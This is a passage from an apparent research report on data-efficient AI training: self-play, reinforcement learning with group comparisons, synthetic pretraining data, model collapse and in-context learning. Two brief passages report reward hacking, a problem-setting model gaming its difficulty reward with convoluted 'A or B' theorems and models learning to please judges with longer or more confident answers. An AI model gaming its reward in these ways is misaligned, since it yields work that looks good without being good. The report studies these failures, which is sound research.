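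Even if loss really did fall faster, the models may not have learned more from each example. Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model, uses more text, or chooses text that is more like the test. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, so training on more code could lower the loss without any improvement in the learning method. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. To isolate sample efficiency, OpenAI would also have to train models with the old and new methods on the same data.

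The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of the loss is irreducible. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in the measure. A drop of 0.1 removes much of the avoidable error if the floor is close to the current loss, but only a little if the floor is far below it.

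Loss also doesn't measure much of what happens after pretraining. The following figures for OpenAI's models come from Anthropic's post, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a broad capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

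The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Broad measures of capability also don't show the sudden change in 2026 that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss data is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, though it provides little evidence about why.

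Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Comparing the old and new algorithms on the same data would show whether any of these breakthroughs let models learn from fewer examples.

### Experiments with a fixed amount of data

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that, for their models and data, training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. The benefit of further passes shrank quickly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes this result as the starting point for later work on how to use extra computation when text has run out.

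Kim and colleagues made well over four passes through their data, and their fivefold saving on web text came partly from averaging several models' predictions. They also tried their methods in mid-training, a stage in which an existing model trains on concentrated material, in this case mathematics. They matched ordinary continued training with 17.5 times less data. Mid-training is closer than training on web text to what a lab must do to teach a capable model one new subject.

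Averaging several models requires running all of them for every answer. Kim and colleagues trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate the group's predictions, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. A lab could therefore do most of the extra computation once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model.

These methods use more computation to reduce the amount of data needed. In 2022, Hoffmann's team recommended the reverse, using more data to reduce computation. Companies with plenty of web text had good reason to prefer using more data, so the historical record may understate how much data they could save if they had to. A lab with many chips but few records about a new training technique might well choose to use more computation instead.

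It is unclear how much that would help them. Kim and colleagues predict that their fivefold saving will persist with more data, but they measured it on 200 million tokens, far fewer than leading models are trained on. Their figures also compare methods at a single point in time. There is no public series showing how much leading models' sample efficiency has improved each year, comparable to the estimates for computation.

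The savings are also modest compared with the gap between AI systems and people, which is about 160,000-fold for DeepSeek's V4 models. Closing it would take more than four separate 17.5-fold improvements multiplied together. And 200 million tokens is equivalent to well over a thousand novels, while the record of a technique invented last month may be a few papers and some experiment logs.

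## Can self-play and trial and error supply the missing examples?

A model with few examples to learn from can sometimes make its own by practising. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules, without any human games. After about four hours of training it played chess better than Stockfish, a leading program that people had refined for years.

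### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combined a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. The search program used these to look ahead. Training repeated the following loop:

1. The network started with random weights, so its first moves were close to random.
2. At each turn, the search explored about 800 continuations, mostly ones that began with promising moves. This produced a better ranking of the moves than the network's first guess.
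3. The program chose a move from this ranking and did the same for the other side until the game ended. The rules then settled who had won.
4. Training adjusted the network so that its first guess came closer to the search's ranking, and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

AlphaZero's search was always a little better than its network alone, so the network could keep learning from it. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate and it could always win about half the time. By contrast, a beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results.

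Three features of board games made this work. First, the rules are exact, so the program could calculate what each move would do. Second, games can be simulated very quickly. DeepMind's full chess run used 44 million games in nine hours, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaZero needed far more experience than a person, but it could generate that experience so quickly that this hardly mattered. Third, the result of a game is unambiguous, so the program couldn't raise its score by fooling a judge.

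Driving has no free and exact simulator. Transformer cites a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared the development of self-driving cars to AlphaZero's self-play. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, rather than hours, because safety and practical concerns limit how quickly each round of learning can happen.

### Learning from a group of attempts

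Language models usually practise without AlphaZero's search. A common approach is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and compare the attempts. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it later used to train its reasoning model R1.

Suppose the model writes 64 answers to one maths problem, and a program gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

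advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 16 of the 64 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +7.9, so a rare success has a large effect.

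If all 64 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, and the same happens when all 64 are correct. When the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^64:

| Chance of success per rollout | Groups of 64 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |
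| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |

A lab needs about 6,400 rollouts to collect 100 groups that contain at least one success if 1 in 10 rollouts succeeds, and about 103,000 if 1 in 1,000 does. Running 103,000 rollouts is feasible for short maths problems but not for tasks that take days.

A model needs some successes to learn from practice, so a lab may first have to raise the success rate with demonstrations, easier versions of the task, or partial credit for useful steps. But someone has to know the task well enough to write the demonstrations or recognise a useful step.

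Reinforcement learning may also do less than it appears to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after this training. The trained versions did better with one try per problem, but the original versions solved as many problems or more when given many tries, sometimes hundreds. Training had mostly made those models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

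That is still valuable because a model that solves a problem once in a million tries may solve it once in a hundred after mastering easier problems that use the same ideas. The lab then needs a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty, and several research groups have tried to get models to write them.

### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes tasks and solves them, and an environment checks the answers. Training rewards the model for solving tasks and for proposing ones that are difficult but solvable. This method needs no human-written tasks, but it starts from a model already trained on a lot of human text.

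When there is no program to check an answer, the model's most common answer can stand in for the correct one. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave each model only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and had it write its own questions. They scored answers by majority vote in arithmetic and algebra, and by tests the model wrote in programming. The models improved at three-digit multiplication, algebra and competitive programming without prepared training questions. But majority voting also rewards any mistake that most of the attempts share.

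The gains from self-play often run out quickly. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two small maths models trained repeatedly on problems with answers supplied by models. By the third round, one model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models practise using software tools. The smaller models peaked around the third round, but one with 3 billion weights was still improving after five. Larger models may keep improving for longer.

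One reason for these plateaus is that the model setting the problems learns to exploit its reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When they rewarded the problem-setter only for difficulty, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B". The theorems became long and convoluted, and practising on them didn't help with the problems the researchers cared about. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which self-play problems look varied but keep exercising the same few skills.

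Bailey and colleagues addressed this by using three copies of the same model, called the Solver, the Conjecturer and the Guide. For each theorem the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes an easier, related theorem. The Solver makes eight attempts to prove each theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide scores each of the Conjecturer's theorems between 0 and 1 for clarity and relevance to the original.

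The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty. The difficulty score is zero if the Solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is one minus the Solver's success rate. If the Solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts and the Guide scores the theorem 0.9, the reward is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.

The researchers ran this on 3,323 theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of them than a related 671-billion-weight model could prove in four tries each. But the small model had trained on these theorems and attempted each of them up to 1,600 times, so a fairer comparison is with the same small model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play passed that model's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own projected ceiling was 7% higher. The invented theorems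 did work as stepping stones, but the improvement was modest.

The researchers didn't write any of the practice problems, but their judgement about what makes a good problem was part of the system. They read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws.

A little human data can also make self-play problems more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 questions under several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The most varied set written without starting examples came from DeepSeek-V4 and scored 12. The score rose to 29 when the prompts drew on a whole human-written dataset. Without such examples, models seem to write mostly the kinds of questions that are familiar from pretraining, which is a problem if the missing skill is unfamiliar.

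In theory, self-play could go much further. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent mathematics as a network of theorems and show that if the network is well connected, the number of theorems a system has proved can grow exponentially. Their result depends on assumptions about how well a trained prover handles theorems close to those it has learned. It also requires a reliable checker, which mathematics has but most other fields lack.

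### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics comes closer to AlphaZero's conditions than any other research field. Lean can check a proof with near certainty, and a model can make as many attempts as a lab will pay for. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Just over a year later, AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

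In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code.

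These were among many open problems solved recently. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 problems in 2026, while people working without AI resolved seven, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

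Some of AI's mathematical results are counterexamples, which sometimes take little more than fast searching to find. To disprove a claim about all numbers, for example, a program only has to find one number that breaks it. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

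AI systems still fail to solve most open problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, and reported 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems. It withdrew three papers a day later. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

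But a low success rate isn't a serious obstacle when checking is easy. A lab can discard the failures and train on the correct proofs, a kind of data that no person could have supplied.

It is less clear how much of this success came from practice. The models could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them, but they could draw on centuries of mathematical writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding a favourite technique in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer and a co-author had published a paper using the technique, and another mathematician had extended it, so the model had found new uses for a method that people had supplied.

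Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that choosing what to prove can be at least as hard. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could instantly prove any true statement would need a way to find the few that matter. Mathematicians find these while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad questions. Ord thinks there is no good training data for this skill, no reliable way to score it, and very little evidence on whether AI systems have it.

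Ord wrote in August 2026, before the largest batch of results, but those results don't settle the question. OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, and the Riemann hypothesis was famous long before computers existed.

The history of group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry, shows how hard it would be to score a new idea. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula for their solutions. A few years later Évariste Galois approached the same question through symmetry, which led to group theory. The value of this approach took a long time to become clear, according to *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematics educator. The academy rejected Galois's papers, which were hard to follow and lacked a complete proof, and the idea took about a century to settle into its accepted form.

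Patel argues in the interview that a benchmark and a training environment are essentially the same thing, so a skill that nobody can test is also hard to train with current methods. For example, a program that scored only finished proofs would have rewarded Abel but not Galois.

### How far does the training carry over?

A shortage of tasks for one skill would matter less if practice at another skill filled the gap. Some controlled experiments have found that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over, at least to closely related tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow routes through city streets using compass directions such as "north", and tested it with relative directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning on the compass version raised accuracy on the relative version from about 81% to 92%. Training the model to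 imitate correct answers instead cut accuracy on the relative version to about 1%.

Huan and colleagues tested transfer to more distant subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of one model only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their abilities in other areas, while those trained by imitation often lost some of those abilities.

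These results suggest that practice can teach more than the answers to particular tasks. But left and right are fairly similar to north and south, and the second experiment mostly tested other skills that examiners can score. Neither result shows whether practising on millions of maths problems would make a model better at deciding which experiment to run next.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues for the more pessimistic view that models do well on the tasks they train on and show "no notable signs of generalization" to new ones. It attributes their strength at coding to the large public record of software development, which includes about 500 million merged code changes a year, and their progress in mathematics largely to better datasets. This history fits the theory, but companies improved their training methods and models at the same time as their data, so we can't tell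 from it how much of the progress came from data. The controlled experiments are also evidence against the claim that models don't generalise at all.

The essay adds that companies would already have superhuman models if they had superhuman data. In mathematics, they have since got superhuman results through practice, without people supplying such data first. The essay's conclusion is therefore more convincing for fields where nobody can check the result.

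Forethought's Tom Davidson is more hopeful that learning in some fields will transfer to others. He told Transformer that a system able to learn law, computer games and drug discovery quickly would probably have mastered an underlying way of learning that it could apply elsewhere. People who move from law to medicine don't have to learn to talk again. Sceptics doubt that a method learned entirely in digital environments would also work in the physical world. Evidence from current models has not settled this disagreement, because it is about a learning algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

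When no program can check a model's work, a lab can use another model as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons chosen because the length, formatting or tone of an answer could mislead them. The judges picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With a marking guide for each case, they scored between 64% and 84%. Judges would probably do better on ordinary work, but training rewards whatever answers the judge prefers, so a model may learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

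Marking guides help a good deal, but writing one requires someone who knows what good work looks like.

### Who builds the practice tasks?

If skills transfer only to nearby tasks, a company has to build a wide range of RL environments. Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that companies were using far too few. Its founders compared this with the period before GPT-3, when researchers trained language models separately for each narrow task. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that could pick up new tasks much more easily.

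Mechanize estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Mechanize thought reinforcement learning would need tasks that take people roughly 10,000 years in total to use as much computation as a leading pretraining run.

Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Mechanize proposed having models recreate existing software. The original program shows what the copy should do, which makes checking much easier. This could supply long and varied programming tasks, but it wouldn't teach a model to decide what software is worth writing. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that companies need more of them.

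Suppliers also struggle to find enough experts. Peter McIntyre, who has had this problem at Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". Recording experts at their normal work doesn't yet solve the problem, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods.

Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, which is still much less than the tens of billions they spend on computing. But spending more doesn't quickly produce more experts. If a speciality has 100 experts, and each practice task takes one of them ten hours to design and check, a set of 10,000 tasks would take all 100 of them about six months of full-time work.

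## Can AI write its own training data?

A lab that can't hire enough experts can have a model write training examples instead. Such synthetic data is already common in pretraining. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team rephrased two trillion tokens of web text for one collection, Nemotron-CC. Writing more text doesn't add knowledge by itself, so the value of synthetic data depends on where its extra information comes from.

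### Where the new information comes from

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing page, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) show a sentence about when and where the Delphi method, a way of polling experts, began. Their model turns it into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. A faithful rewrite adds no facts, but it helps because the new model trains on the same fact in several forms.

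Models often don't stay faithful to the source when they rewrite documents. When Yu and Xiong had a small model turn documents into exercises, only 35% of the exercises had a relevant question and a correct answer. Training the model to stick to its source raised that share to 96%.

In distillation, the information comes from a stronger model, which got it from its own training data. Rephrasing can accidentally include some distillation, because the rewriting model may add information from its own training data. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) mixed educational web pages with rewrites by SmolLM2, a small model whose training data included better maths and code than those pages did. They estimated that rewrites never make up much more than a third of the best mixture for general web text. For maths and code,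 the best mixture was eventually all rewrites.

A lab can also have a model write many answers and train it on those that pass a check. Here the new information comes from the check, as it does in reinforcement learning. An imperfect check may be good enough for easy tasks but not for hard ones. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, and the check accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones:

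| Share of answers that are right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 95% |

Unsolved research problems are more like the case in the bottom row. Lean's proof checker is accurate enough for them, but a check that accepts one in every 50 wrong answers would fill the training data with mistakes.

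Simulation produces data by following rules, so the information comes from whoever worked out the rules. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a simple version that takes about 3,000 maths problems, changes the numbers and recalculates the answers. This gives any number of correct examples, but only about 3,000 kinds of problem.

Some researchers train models on artificial patterns before showing them any real text, hoping to teach general skills such as keeping track of several things at once. One such pattern is a string of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tried this with four text collections and three sizes of model, the largest with 3 billion weights. In nine of the 12 combinations, average test scores rose by at least 0.6 points, and the mean gain among those nine was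 1.6 points. The same number of extra training steps on ordinary text made little difference.

That gain is easy to get but small. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that the benefit of artificial patterns shrinks as the amount of real text grows. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on that text several times worked better than using any of the artificial patterns. And nobody can write a simulator for something whose rules are unknown, such as how a market will react to a new product.

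### How far can a model stretch the text it has?

If a stronger model writes the synthetic text, it is hard to tell whether the benefit comes from better use of the original text or from distillation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this problem by using no outside model to write the text. They had 50 billion tokens of web text and enough computation to train a model with 3 billion weights on a trillion. The obvious approach was to go over the text 20 times. They compared this with the following method:

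1. Find pairs of related documents, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and a program that implements it.
2. Train a model to write the second document in each pair when given the first.
3. Use this model to write 125 billion tokens of new documents, then train a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and misses many of the connections between them. The new documents made some of those connections explicit, so the extra information was already in the original collection.

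The synthetic text raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 0.84 points compared with repeating the real text. Training on 482 billion tokens of real text, almost ten times as much, raised it by 1.73 points. The synthetic text therefore gave about half the benefit of the extra real text, even though 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained a factual error, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

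Roberts and colleagues found that rephrasing can also work with almost no outside help. They started with 5 billion tokens of real text and trained each rewriter only on that text and 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten as examples of the task. Adding the rewrites to the training data worked better than repeating the real text at every model size up to 3 billion weights. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the computing budget grew from the equivalent of three passes over the real text to 24.

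A model can even predict some text better than the model that wrote part of its training data. In another of Roberts and colleagues' experiments, a model with 22 billion weights trained on a mixture that was 32% SmolLM2 rewrites, using about a tenth of SmolLM2's training computation. It predicted text from 10 of 16 sources better than SmolLM2 did. SmolLM2 was still slightly better on average, but its lead on code was large enough to account for that.

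Estimates of how much real text rephrasing can replace vary. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reused the 200 million tokens of web text from the same group's work on the fivefold saving. They used an outside model with 8 billion weights to rewrite each document 32 times. A small model trained on the result did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. Joining each document and its rewrites into one long text raised this to 1.64 times. Another version, which inserted explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, reached 1.80 times.

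Yu and Xiong report that their method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repetition, in models with up to 2 billion weights. But they measured accuracy on nine tests, while Kim and colleagues measured how well their models predicted web text. Turning pages into questions and answers may prepare models especially well for tests. Yu and Xiong's 1.1-billion-weight model scored slightly higher on average than a model trained only on fresh text, but it did worse at choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

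### Does it help to mix in human text?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Models learned no faster from web pages rephrased by a model than from ordinary web pages. With a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web pages, they reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Model-written textbooks, generated from outlines, did considerably worse than web pages when used alone. The web pages were unfiltered, so rephrasing may have helped partly by cleaning up bad writing.

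Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rephrasing. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave an average score of 13.77.

| Rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
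| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing in web text improved the score for all four formats, though hardly at all for maths problems. In a separate test, the best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic, while Kang and colleagues' best were around 30%. The best share of synthetic text seems to depend on the quality of both kinds of text and on what the tests measure.

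Mixing helps partly because models tend to write in a narrow range of styles. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models each turn 1,000 web pages into maths problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's messier output did better. Using a bigger model to do the rewriting didn't reliably help. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, the benefit levelled off at about 1 billion weights, and Kang and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 8 billion.

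*It's All Training* is an apparent exception. Its models trained only on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few smaller sources. A 600-million-weight model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on English Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. But the models that generated SYNTH had learned from a leading model's answers, so some of the gain was probably distillation. SYNTH also did badly in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, scoring 10.03 against 13.77 for the best web text. The two studies used different tests and web text, which may explain why they disagree.

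*DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a program that decides how to edit each passage. This method did better without added web text than two other rewriting methods did with added web text. But it left good passages unchanged, so its output already mixed human and synthetic text.

The order of training may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that mixing in synthetic data throughout training left a lasting error. Training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards could reduce this error, but if the synthetic data was poor enough, the real data didn't undo the harm.

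### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that training on synthetic data can make language models much worse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. After several rounds the models were producing repetitive nonsense, a failure called model collapse.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes an obscure training method, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. If it then writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them describes the method. If the next model sees only those documents, it can't learn about the method, and neither can any model after it.

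But this collapse happens only if the lab throws away the original documents. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept the real data and added each round's output to it, and the models did not collapse. In a simple statistical model they also analysed, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's data replaced the last, but never rose above about 1.64 times its first-round level when the data accumulated.

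Later experiments with language models also favour keeping old data. Yu and Xiong's method closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text when they kept the synthetic text from earlier rounds, but only 57% when they discarded it.

Some researchers had warned that making even 1% of the training data synthetic could cause collapse. Kang and colleagues found no such effect with rephrased text at the scales they tested, though model-written textbooks did cause some of the predicted damage. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, but AI systems that repeatedly trained their own successors would go through many.

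### The human-quality ceiling

These pretraining experiments test models on human text or on questions with known answers. They show that models can learn more from what people have written, but not that synthetic text can teach a model to do better work than people.

Forethought's Tom Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a lab can easily get from human experts and their work. Below this ceiling, a lab can get better data by filtering what it has or paying better experts. Once it has demonstrations from the best researchers, there is nobody better to hire, so further improvement requires AI to construct better examples than any it has seen.

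Synthetic data can stop helping well before that point. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on preference data, which trains models using judgments about which of two answers is better. Synthetic preferences gave good results for a small fraction of the cost, but buying more soon stopped helping. Human preferences eventually matched or beat them for general helpfulness, at more than ten times the cost, but didn't catch up for summaries within the budgets tested. Mixing the two did not achieve both the low cost of synthetic data and the better eventual results of human data. The experiment did not use leading models to write or judge the answers, which might have improved the best results synthetic data could reach.

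AI has already passed the human-quality ceiling in some areas, including board games and parts of mathematics. Davidson points out that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This lets human experts build RL environments in which models learn to outperform the experts. Davidson therefore expects the ceiling to slow progress but not stop it.

### Learning from slower thinking

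Even without a reliable way to check its answers, AI could produce better examples by spending much longer on each one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method built on this idea, called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a model uses more time, tools or copies of itself to give better answers than it could give straight away. In the distillation step, training teaches the model to give those better answers quickly. The improved model then repeats both steps. AlphaZero learned in much the same way, using search for the amplification step.

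Suppose a model has to say whether each of 100 proposed changes to a training method will work. It gets 60 right, for two different reasons:

- For 80 of the proposals, it understands the issue but makes random slips, so it is right 75% of the time.
- For the other 20, it is always wrong, because it believes that anything that works in a small trial will work in a large one.

If the model answers each question 21 times and takes the majority answer, its random mistakes mostly cancel out, and it gets more than 99% of the first 80 questions right. If training then teaches it to give these majority answers on the first try, its score rises from 60 to almost 80 without human help.

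A second round adds almost nothing. All 21 attempts rely on the same false belief about small trials, so the majority answer is still wrong on the last 20 proposals, and training on those answers reinforces the mistake.

The model could use extra time in better ways than voting, such as breaking a problem into parts, doing calculations or looking for counterexamples. It might then find that a mistaken belief conflicts with something else it has learned. But if the belief is consistent with all of its other beliefs, extra time won't reveal the mistake, and somebody has to run the large trial. Iterated distillation and amplification is therefore more promising for finding a mistake in a derivation than for predicting whether a new training method will work at full scale.

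### What synthetic data can't supply

Synthetic data is most useful when a lab has the right kind of data but too little of it. It can also improve quality up to the human level. In one of Niklaus and colleagues' tests, replacing half of a high-quality web collection with rewritten low-quality pages raised the average score from 11.82 to 12.99.

AI-written data helps least with gaps in coverage, where the existing data doesn't show a skill at all. The models in *It's All Training* did much worse than a competing model of similar size on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, because the articles their training data was based on didn't contain that knowledge.

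A newly invented training technique is a less extreme case, because at least a few papers and some code describe it. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, notes that models learn very inefficiently from small specialist datasets, and proposes expanding them into large, varied synthetic ones. Davidson thinks AI systems would need to do something similar for their own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because they have seen millions of explanations of it and programs that use it, and a handful of AI-written papers about a new technique wouldn't teach it as well.

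Data on research taste is harder to expand this way, since papers seldom mention the ideas that researchers dropped. A model could invent a plausible account of how the researchers made their choices, but their paper would not show whether it was true.

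## Can AI learn a new task from its context alone?

A lab with only a few papers on a new technique can put them directly into a model's input instead of training on them. This relies on in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. How much it helps research depends on whether models can learn something new from their input or only apply familiar skills to new material.

### Why a few examples can be enough

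Each training example changes a model's weights only slightly, so the model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it can use it reliably. One appearance in the context can be enough, because a transformer can draw on any earlier part of its input as it writes each token. For example, if a word list in the context gives a word's meaning once, the model can look it up whenever the word appears.

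Models learn how to pick up new tasks from context during pretraining. Many documents define a term on one page and use it on the next, and a model predicts the second page better if it uses the first. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The prompt needs few examples because the model has already gone through pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens and has poor sample efficiency.

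In 2022 Garg and colleagues isolated the effect with simple formulas. They trained transformers from scratch on prompts that listed inputs and outputs of a linear formula with 20 unknown coefficients, which changed with every prompt. The trained models could predict the outputs of formulas that were not in their training data. Their error fell with each added example, nearly as fast as that of least squares, the standard statistical method, and was close to zero after about 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 unknowns. But the models had already learned how to fit a linear formula during training, so the examples in each prompt only had to identify the coefficients.

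### A language from one book

The best-known test with real material uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that hardly appears on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, then has to translate new sentences.

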